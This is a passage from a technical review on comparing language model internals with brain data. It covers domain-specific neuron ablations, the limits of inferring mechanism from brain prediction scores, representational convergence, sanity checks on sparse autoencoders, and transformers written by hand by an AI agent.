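| Domain of the neurons | Accuracy lost on tasks in the same domain | On tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | under 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 |
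| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 |

Han and colleagues report averages of 25.9 points within a domain and 2.5 across domains. The within-domain average depends heavily on formal reasoning, which has 20 of the 46 tasks and therefore 380 of the 580 within-domain pairs. If all four domains count equally, the average is 19.1. Some of the formal reasoning tasks are also very similar, such as the same kind of sum in digits and in words, so we would expect them to share neurons. But the separation also appears in the other three domains and in each of the six models. In GPT-2, which can't do the reasoning tasks, language was separate from the rest but the three kinds of reasoning weren't separate from one another, so shared vocabulary is unlikely to explain the whole result.

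The experiment avoids the main objection to the language network study, because replacing activations with those from a similar problem keeps the model close to its normal state, and the researchers got similar results with averages and zeros. The researchers also found a way to damage language while leaving reasoning almost intact, which the language network study could not. But "language" means different things in the two studies. Most of Han and colleagues' language tasks test agreement and similar rules, and a model can fail these, for example by confusing "man" with "men", and still understand an arithmetic problem.

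This is the weakest of the experiments as a comparison with the brain, however, because it uses no brain recordings. The researchers assigned tasks to brain networks based on earlier research, and they note that nobody has tested many of these tasks in a scanner. Their result shows that models divide tasks into much the same groups as the brain does, but not that the neurons for social reasoning, say, resemble activity in the brain's theory-of-mind network.

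### Do the results conflict?

| Study | How the researchers chose the units | What they did | What they measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinier and colleagues | similarity to EEG | set heads to zero | accuracy on the same task |
| AlKhamissi and colleagues | response to sentences over nonwords | set units to zero | language tests |
| Merlin and Toneva | no selection | trained against brain prediction | probes for linguistic information |
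| Sagimbayeva and Dong | effect on sentiment answers | copied activations from altered text | brain score |
| Han and colleagues | effect on task answers | copied activations from altered problems | accuracy on the other tasks |

Only Pinier and colleagues chose units for being brain-like, so their result is compatible with the others. Suppose a model has 1,000 units, ten of which process language and account for most of its performance. The activity of all ten resembles brain activity, but so does that of 90 others that contribute nothing. A test comparing responses to sentences and nonwords would find the ten, which would be both important and brain-like, as AlKhamissi and colleagues reported. Ranking units by resemblance to the brain would find all 100, and 90 of those could be removed without reducing performance.

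The result can depend even on how importance is scored. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) looked for neurons specific to Chinese or to English in 17 models. By one measure of importance, removing the Chinese neurons hurt Chinese more than English in every model, but in 12 of them removing the English neurons didn't clearly hurt English more than Chinese. By another measure, the contrast between the two languages was reversed. A finding that brain-like units are or aren't important therefore needs to hold for more than one way of choosing them.

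The studies also differ in the kind of brain activity they use. Pinier and colleagues compared a model's activity on word puzzles with frontal EEG from people looking at pictures. AlKhamissi and colleagues, like Merlin and Toneva, used fMRI from people reading the same text as the model, which makes it easier to detect a shared use of language. Nobody has yet ranked a model's units by their match with the language network, removed the best matches and tested the model on language, so the weak link found in the pattern task may or may not hold for language.

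## What does a match or a mismatch say about interpretability methods?

It is tempting to count a match with brain data in favour of the interpretability method behind it. Written out, the argument has three steps:

1. A method reports a structure S in a language model, such as a set of SAE features or a type of attention head.
2. S predicts brain recordings better than suitable controls do.
3. Therefore S is a real part of how the model works.

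The first step only records the method's output. The second depends on how well the researchers dealt with leakage, sentence length and other statistical confounds. Even if they dealt with them all, the conclusion doesn't follow. Researchers compute S from the model's activations, so the activations contain the information in S whether or not any brain does. It remains open whether the model relies on S, in the units that the method describes, because the model would answer every prompt the same way even if human brains worked on entirely different principles.

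The argument therefore also assumes that a structure is unlikely to appear in both a brain recording and an analysis of a model unless the model uses it. This can't be taken for granted, because in the pattern task, how brain-like an attention head was had only a weak relationship to how important it was.

### From prediction to mechanism

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, translated a common line of reasoning in neuroscience into formal logic:

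- If a model correlates with human brain or behavioural data, it does what humans do.
- This model correlates with the data.
- Therefore it does what humans do.

The argument is valid, but Guest and Martin think hardly anyone, if asked directly, would defend its first premise, that a model does what humans do if it correlates with human data. They find the converse defensible, that a model will correlate with human data if it does what humans do. But inferring from the correlation that the model does what humans do is then the fallacy of affirming the consequent. They illustrate this with two clocks that have identical faces, one with clockwork inside and the other with a chip. Each clock predicts the other perfectly, but opening the digital one reveals nothing about gears.

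They also point out that researchers apply the rule selectively. Image changes that people can't see can make a network mistake a panda for a gibbon. Such a network doesn't do what humans do, so by the same rule it shouldn't correlate with human data. Researchers usually conclude instead that the network needs more work.

Guest and Martin discuss inferences from models to brains. Inferring what is inside a model from a brain match is weaker, because even a structure that the model really uses won't always predict brain data. The model may use a structure that no brain has.

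*Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2022) supports the criticism with experiments on vision. It describes work in which researchers added small patches of pixels to photographs that gave away the object's category, and networks learned to use the patches and ignore the objects. With the patches in certain places, these networks scored as high as networks trained on ordinary photographs when representational similarity analysis (RSA) compared them with recordings from macaque visual cortex. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well* (Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues) reports that, after training and fitting, nine networks of different designs all predicted fMRI responses to pictures of objects well, so a good score does little to identify which design is closest to the brain.

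Bowers and colleagues want researchers to replace overall prediction scores with controlled experiments that vary one property of the stimulus to test a hypothesis about it. In language research, scrambled text and minimal pairs come closest to this. If S is supposed to represent grammatical number, changing "he smiles" to "they smile" should change S and the brain response in corresponding ways, while using a different verb should not.

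Defenders of prediction scores, including Schrimpf, objected that Bowers and colleagues dispute the leading models without producing alternatives. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) argue that large networks let researchers study the full range of human representations while still considering individual psychological findings. Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, side more with the critics. They report that networks' visual strategies are becoming less like people's as networks become larger and more accurate.

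Prediction could still serve as a first filter even if most of the criticism is right. A regression on existing recordings costs far less than a new experiment, so it makes sense to run it first and follow up the structures that predict the recordings well. But a filter should give similar results on similar tests, and the vision benchmarks often don't. Bowers and colleagues report that, across the models on one public leaderboard, scores on two tests of the same visual area correlated at only 0.42. One network ranked in the top ten on one test and outside the top 110 on the other.

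Serre and Pavlick compare predictive success with Ptolemy's epicycles, which predicted the planets' positions accurately from a false theory. They value interpretability more as a source of hypotheses about the brain. For example, adding a certain vector to a language model's activations can turn "good" into "bad", which suggests looking for similar arithmetic in neural activity, as Zhu and colleagues did with single neurons. This use of interpretability doesn't depend on the three-step argument, because the brain experiment tests a claim about the brain.

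### How far a match should change our minds

An argument that fails as a proof can still provide evidence. Guest and Martin warn that probabilistic versions of the inference face the same constraints, and Bayes' rule shows what the main constraint is. Let p be the probability that S is real before the brain comparison, a the probability of a match if S is real, and b the probability of a match if it isn't. After a match,

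probability that S is real = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b).

A match is evidence only to the extent that a is larger than b. With typical controls, b may be quite large, because almost any features computed from a text carry some information about what its words mean. The table uses even odds (p = 0.5) and invented values for a and b.

| Type of test | Match if S is real (a) | Match if S is not real (b) | Belief after a match | Belief after a mismatch |
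|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak controls | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| Strong controls | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Strong controls, noisy data | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.42 |

With weak controls, a match hardly changes belief. Better controls that cut b from 0.6 to 0.2 raise belief after a match from 0.57 to 0.80, even if the brain score doesn't improve. In the last row, a match is strong evidence, but a mismatch is weak evidence because even a real structure fails the test 70% of the time. Many of the tests on single neurons and small ECoG datasets probably belong in that row.

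Ten independent matches with weak controls would raise belief to 0.95. But if all ten studies share a confound, such as word meaning, it can produce all ten matches, and together they may provide little more evidence than one.

The value of a also depends on how often brains share the structures that models use. Suppose brains share half of these structures, and the probability of a match is 0.8 for a shared structure and 0.2 for an unshared one. Then a is 0.5, and a match with strong controls moves belief to 0.71 instead of 0.80.

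### Do independent systems arrive at the same representations?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks represent data in increasingly similar ways as they grow, even if they differ in design or learn from different kinds of data. They suggested that this happens because the networks all approximate the same statistical structure of the world. If brains do too, a match between a brain and a model would be more than a coincidence.

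*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) says the evidence is overwhelming that representations in models and the human brain converge, but that researchers disagree about what they converge to. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues derive three predictions: models should match the brain better if they are larger, trained on more kinds of tasks, or trained on several kinds of data, such as text and images. The evidence from language models is mixed on at least the first prediction.

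Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two statistical reasons why larger networks can look more alike than they are. One is width. Even if two sets of vectors are unrelated, chance correlations between their dimensions don't average out to zero. For centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure of overall similarity, the chance score grows roughly in proportion to

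number of dimensions / number of items compared.

The other is depth. Researchers often report the best match among all pairs of layers, and the number of pairs grows from 144 for two 12-layer networks to 2,304 for two 48-layer networks.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items in one network, repeated the whole search for the best pair, and used the shuffled scores to set the zero point. This removed most of the convergence in overall similarity. The networks still matched on which items are each other's nearest neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours are. Gröger and colleagues call this narrower claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that correcting for the best pair of layers can remove a real trend, so convergence in overall similarity is still an open question.

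A shared design can also make networks similar. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.864 between untrained language models and 0.612 between trained ones, so training made them less alike. This undermines some of the evidence for convergence between models, but a shared design doesn't explain a match with the brain, which isn't a transformer.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues on philosophical grounds that similarity alone doesn't make something a representation, and that one also has to know how the system uses it. The same objection applies to S. Even if a brain and a model agreed completely about which sentences are similar, they could produce that agreement with different features and attention heads.

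### Why equal scores can't identify the right features

A model's vectors can be described with many sets of axes, or bases. An interpretability method such as an SAE picks out one of them as the natural one. It is hard to confirm that choice with brain scores, because ordinary regression gives the same predictions in every basis.

Let X hold the original features and w their weights. Multiplying X by any invertible matrix A gives new features Z = XA. With the weights A⁻¹w, the new features predict

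Z(A⁻¹w) = XAA⁻¹w = Xw,

which is what the old ones predicted. Take the earlier example of a voxel that responds with three units for every person in a sentence and one for every rare word. Replace the two features with their sum and their difference:

3 × people + 1 × rare words = 2 × (people + rare words) + 1 × (people − rare words).

The predictions are identical for every sentence, including new ones, so the score doesn't show whether the voxel responds to people and rare words or to the sum and difference of those two features.

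With a ridge penalty, the choice of basis affects the fit somewhat, because the penalty depends on the size of the weights. With λ = 1, the original features gave weights of 2 and 1. Fitting their sum and difference with the same penalty, then converting the weights back to the original features, gives about 2.38 and 1.05. The weights differ only because the new features have a larger scale. Dividing both new features by √2 makes the change of basis a rotation, and the ridge predictions then match those from the original features. RSA based on straight-line distances also gives the same result after a rotation.

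An SAE is not an invertible change of basis, since it has more features than the vector has dimensions and sets negative values to zero. The problem remains, though. The SAE rebuilds the vector as x̂ = W₂f + b, so for any weights w on the rebuilt vector,

w · x̂ = (W₂ᵀw) · f + constant.

A regression on the features f can therefore make any prediction that a regression on the rebuilt vector can. This holds for every dictionary that rebuilds the vector well, even one whose directions mean nothing. With limited data and a regression penalty, a poor dictionary may do worse in practice. But Lepori and colleagues' finding that SAE features predicted voxels about as well as Gemma's ordinary vectors is not evidence that Gemma uses those features.

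The number of features needed is more informative, because it depends on the basis. A voxel that responds only to the sum of people and rare words needs one feature in the new basis and two in the old. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random rotation would spread one feature over nearly all the axes. If a few SAE features predicted a voxel as well as hundreds of features from rotated vectors, that would be some evidence for the SAE's way of dividing up the vectors.

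So far this evidence is weak, because Lepori and colleagues' short lists of SAE features did no better than similarly short lists of Gemma's ordinary dimensions. A better test would use much more data and compare how the brain score changes with the number of features allowed for the SAE, for Gemma's vectors and for random rotations of those vectors.

### Three explanations for a mismatch

When a structure found in a language model fails to predict brain data, the interpretability method may have been wrong about the model, the brain may solve the task differently, or the recording may be too coarse to show the structure. Different evidence would support each explanation.

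| Explanation | Supporting evidence |
|---|---|
| The method was wrong | Changing S in the model affects behaviour no more than changing comparable parts |
| The brain works differently | S matters in the model, and the recording can detect signals of similar size and detail, but not S |
| The recording is too coarse | The analysis also misses a signal like S that researchers have planted in realistic simulated data |

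A mismatch alone can't refute a claim about the model because the prediction of a match rests on several assumptions at once:

model uses S + brain uses S + recording can show it → match.

If there is no match, at least one of three assumptions is false: that the model uses S, that the brain uses S, or that the recording could have shown the brain using it. The result doesn't identify which. Suppose the assumptions are independent, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, and a match occurs if and only if all three are true. The probability of a match is then 0.18. A mismatch lowers the probabilities of the less likely assumptions most. The first falls only from 0.90 to 0.88, while the second falls from 0.50 to 0.39 and the third from 0.40 to 0.27.

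For example, there is causal evidence that the network uses its grammatical number units, so Lakretz and colleagues' failure to find equivalent cells in people should hardly affect anyone's view of the network.

A mismatch can also depend on what counts as the same mechanism. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks this about pairs of language models and lists five ways in which two mechanisms can correspond:

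- They do the same job.
- They appear at the same stage of training.
- They occupy similar positions, such as the middle layers.
- They interact with other components in the same way.
- They have the same geometry in the network's weights or activations.

Trott tested some of these on attention heads that attend to the previous token. The Pythia developers had trained nine versions of each of four small models on the same data, changing only the random starting point. The heads emerged at about the same time in all of them, after roughly 2 billion tokens, but their positions varied considerably more than their timing.

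If the same kind of head appears in different places in models with identical designs and training text, then failing to find a fixed correspondence between layers and brain regions is weak evidence about whether a model and a brain do similar things. Comparing two copies of a model also provides a useful baseline. If S from one copy does not match S from the other on the measure used for the brain comparison, a mismatch with a brain is unsurprising.

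### Tests on systems that people already understand

Researchers can't check an analysis of a brain or a large language model against a known correct answer, so some have tested analysis methods on systems whose workings they know.

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I. The chip has 3,510 transistors, and engineers understand it completely. Jonas and Kording treated three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours.

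They first removed one transistor at a time and tested whether each game would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games from starting. The other 385 were each necessary for only one or two of the games. These transistors perform simple operations, such as part of an addition, that only some of the games use, though a researcher could mistake some of them for "*Donkey Kong* transistors".

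Other methods had similar problems. Some transistors seemed tuned to the brightness of the last pixel drawn on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it. Activity averaged over a region of the chip, a rough equivalent of fMRI, had rhythms like those in brain recordings, but these were by-products of the computation. A method that summarises activity with a few components did better and recovered the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing. Jonas and Kording conclude that the methods found real structure without explaining how the chip processes information.

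Like their removal experiment, ablations in language models can show that a component matters for a task without showing what it does. Jonas and Kording suggest that the results would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation. Pairs of prompts that differ in only one respect, such as the sums that Han and colleagues used, are closer to a single operation than a whole video game is.

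### Readable features from random networks

A network with random weights is a useful test for SAEs because it hasn't learned anything. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on normal Pythia models and on copies with randomised weights. They had a language model describe each feature from the texts that activated it, then measured how well the description identified the tokens that activate the feature in other texts. In many settings, especially in larger models, features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones.

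In trained models, however, features in deeper layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in random models they mostly still responded to one or a few. A feature that detects the word "river" is easy to describe, and it may also help predict brain activity, since word meaning accounts for much of a typical brain score. A feature can therefore be readable and match the brain without reflecting anything the model learned. Gemma's features for scenery and emotions seem broader than single-word detectors, but only the same brain analysis on an untrained Gemma could show how much of their match with the brain depends on training.

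*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on artificial data built from 3,200 known features. Each feature was a random direction in 100 dimensions. About 20 were active at a time, and some were much more common than others. All four types of SAE tested explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three, including Matryoshka, recovered only 7 to 9%. The SAEs found mainly the most common features, because those contribute most to the reconstruction.

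This suggests another reason why Lepori and colleagues found that the broad features of a Matryoshka SAE predict brain activity better than the narrow ones. They suspected that the scanner averages out narrow preferences. But the SAE may also have got many of the narrow features wrong, in which case better recordings wouldn't help. Real features are probably not random directions, so the recovery rates for Gemma could be quite different.

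Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the layer Lepori and colleagues used, but kept part of each SAE at or near its random starting values. These SAEs did nearly as well as normal ones on readability (0.87 against 0.90) and on detecting known concepts (0.69 against 0.72), and about as well on editing the model's answers (0.73 against 0.72). In one version, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start. Up to 36% of its squared length could still change, so the SAE could learn a good deal. Even so, passing the usual tests doesn't show that an SAE has found the model's own features. The partly random SAEs would also be a good control for brain comparisons.

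### Models written by hand

The most direct way to know what is inside a model is to write its weights in code instead of training it. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent, Claude, do this. The agent wrote small transformers for 13 exact tasks, such as multiplication and sorting, and its final models answered every test question correctly. For greatest common divisors, it implemented Euclid's algorithm as a block of three units that repeats 1,000 times. To check that people could understand the models, the researchers had one Claude session describe each model in at most 200 words and another rebuild it from the description. The rebuilt models also made no errors on the 13 tasks.

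The agent then wrote features to predict the fMRI responses of one person listening to stories. Only the final regression was fitted to the brain data. The features did worse than GPT-2 XL, which scored 0.079, until a single step raised their score from 0.067 to 0.104. The features added in that step encoded only each word's position in the story, not its meaning, and scored about 0.090 on their own. The average response started unusually high in every scan and ended unusually low, whatever the story was about. The table shows the scores on ten stories that the agent had not used.

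| Features | Whole scans | Without the start and end of each scan |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.046 | 0.047 |
| Hand-written, before the jump | 0.032 | 0.030 |
| Hand-written, after the jump | 0.043 | 0.023 |

The position features improved results on the whole scans but made them worse once the researchers removed the edges. Mehta and colleagues could find the problem because they could read the features. In an ordinary language model, the same information would have been hidden among thousands of numbers.

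They removed the edges of the scans and had the agent start again. The best new model was a word list that assigns words to 43 categories, such as animals or perception, and averages the categories over the last few words at four time scales. It scored 0.0851, and GPT-2 XL scored 0.0826. The small lead may be luck, because the agent tried 3,949 versions on the same three test stories. GPT-2 XL also had only ten words of preceding context, and it did better in the auditory cortex and Broca's area. Still, the word list has no component that predicts the next word, so GPT-2 XL's similar score can't be evidence that such a component matters for the match.

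Mehta and colleagues also tested whether brain data can show that two models share computations. Google's Gemini, a different agent, had written a program that uses 14 known computations, including edge and curvature detectors, to predict responses in the visual cortex. Claude described the program in 185 words, and fresh sessions rebuilt it four times from that description. The researchers compared these versions with an early layer of AlexNet, a trained image network that is not based on the program.

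| Comparison with the original program | Rebuilt versions | AlexNet layer |
|---|---|---|
| Brain score (original: 0.488) | 0.451 | 0.461 |
| Similarity of accuracy across voxels | at least 0.96 | at least 0.96 |
| Similarity of predicted responses to each image | 0.86 to 0.88 | 0.81 |
| The same, without what simple edge filters predict | 0.64 to 0.69 | 0.50 |

Judged by brain score alone, AlexNet would have seemed slightly closer to the original than the rebuilt versions did, and the map of well-predicted voxels didn't distinguish them. The researchers could see the shared computations only by comparing predictions image by image, most clearly after removing what almost any vision model gets right. Even then, the rebuilt versions agreed more with one another (0.77 to 0.83) than with the original, so the description had conveyed only some of what the program computes.
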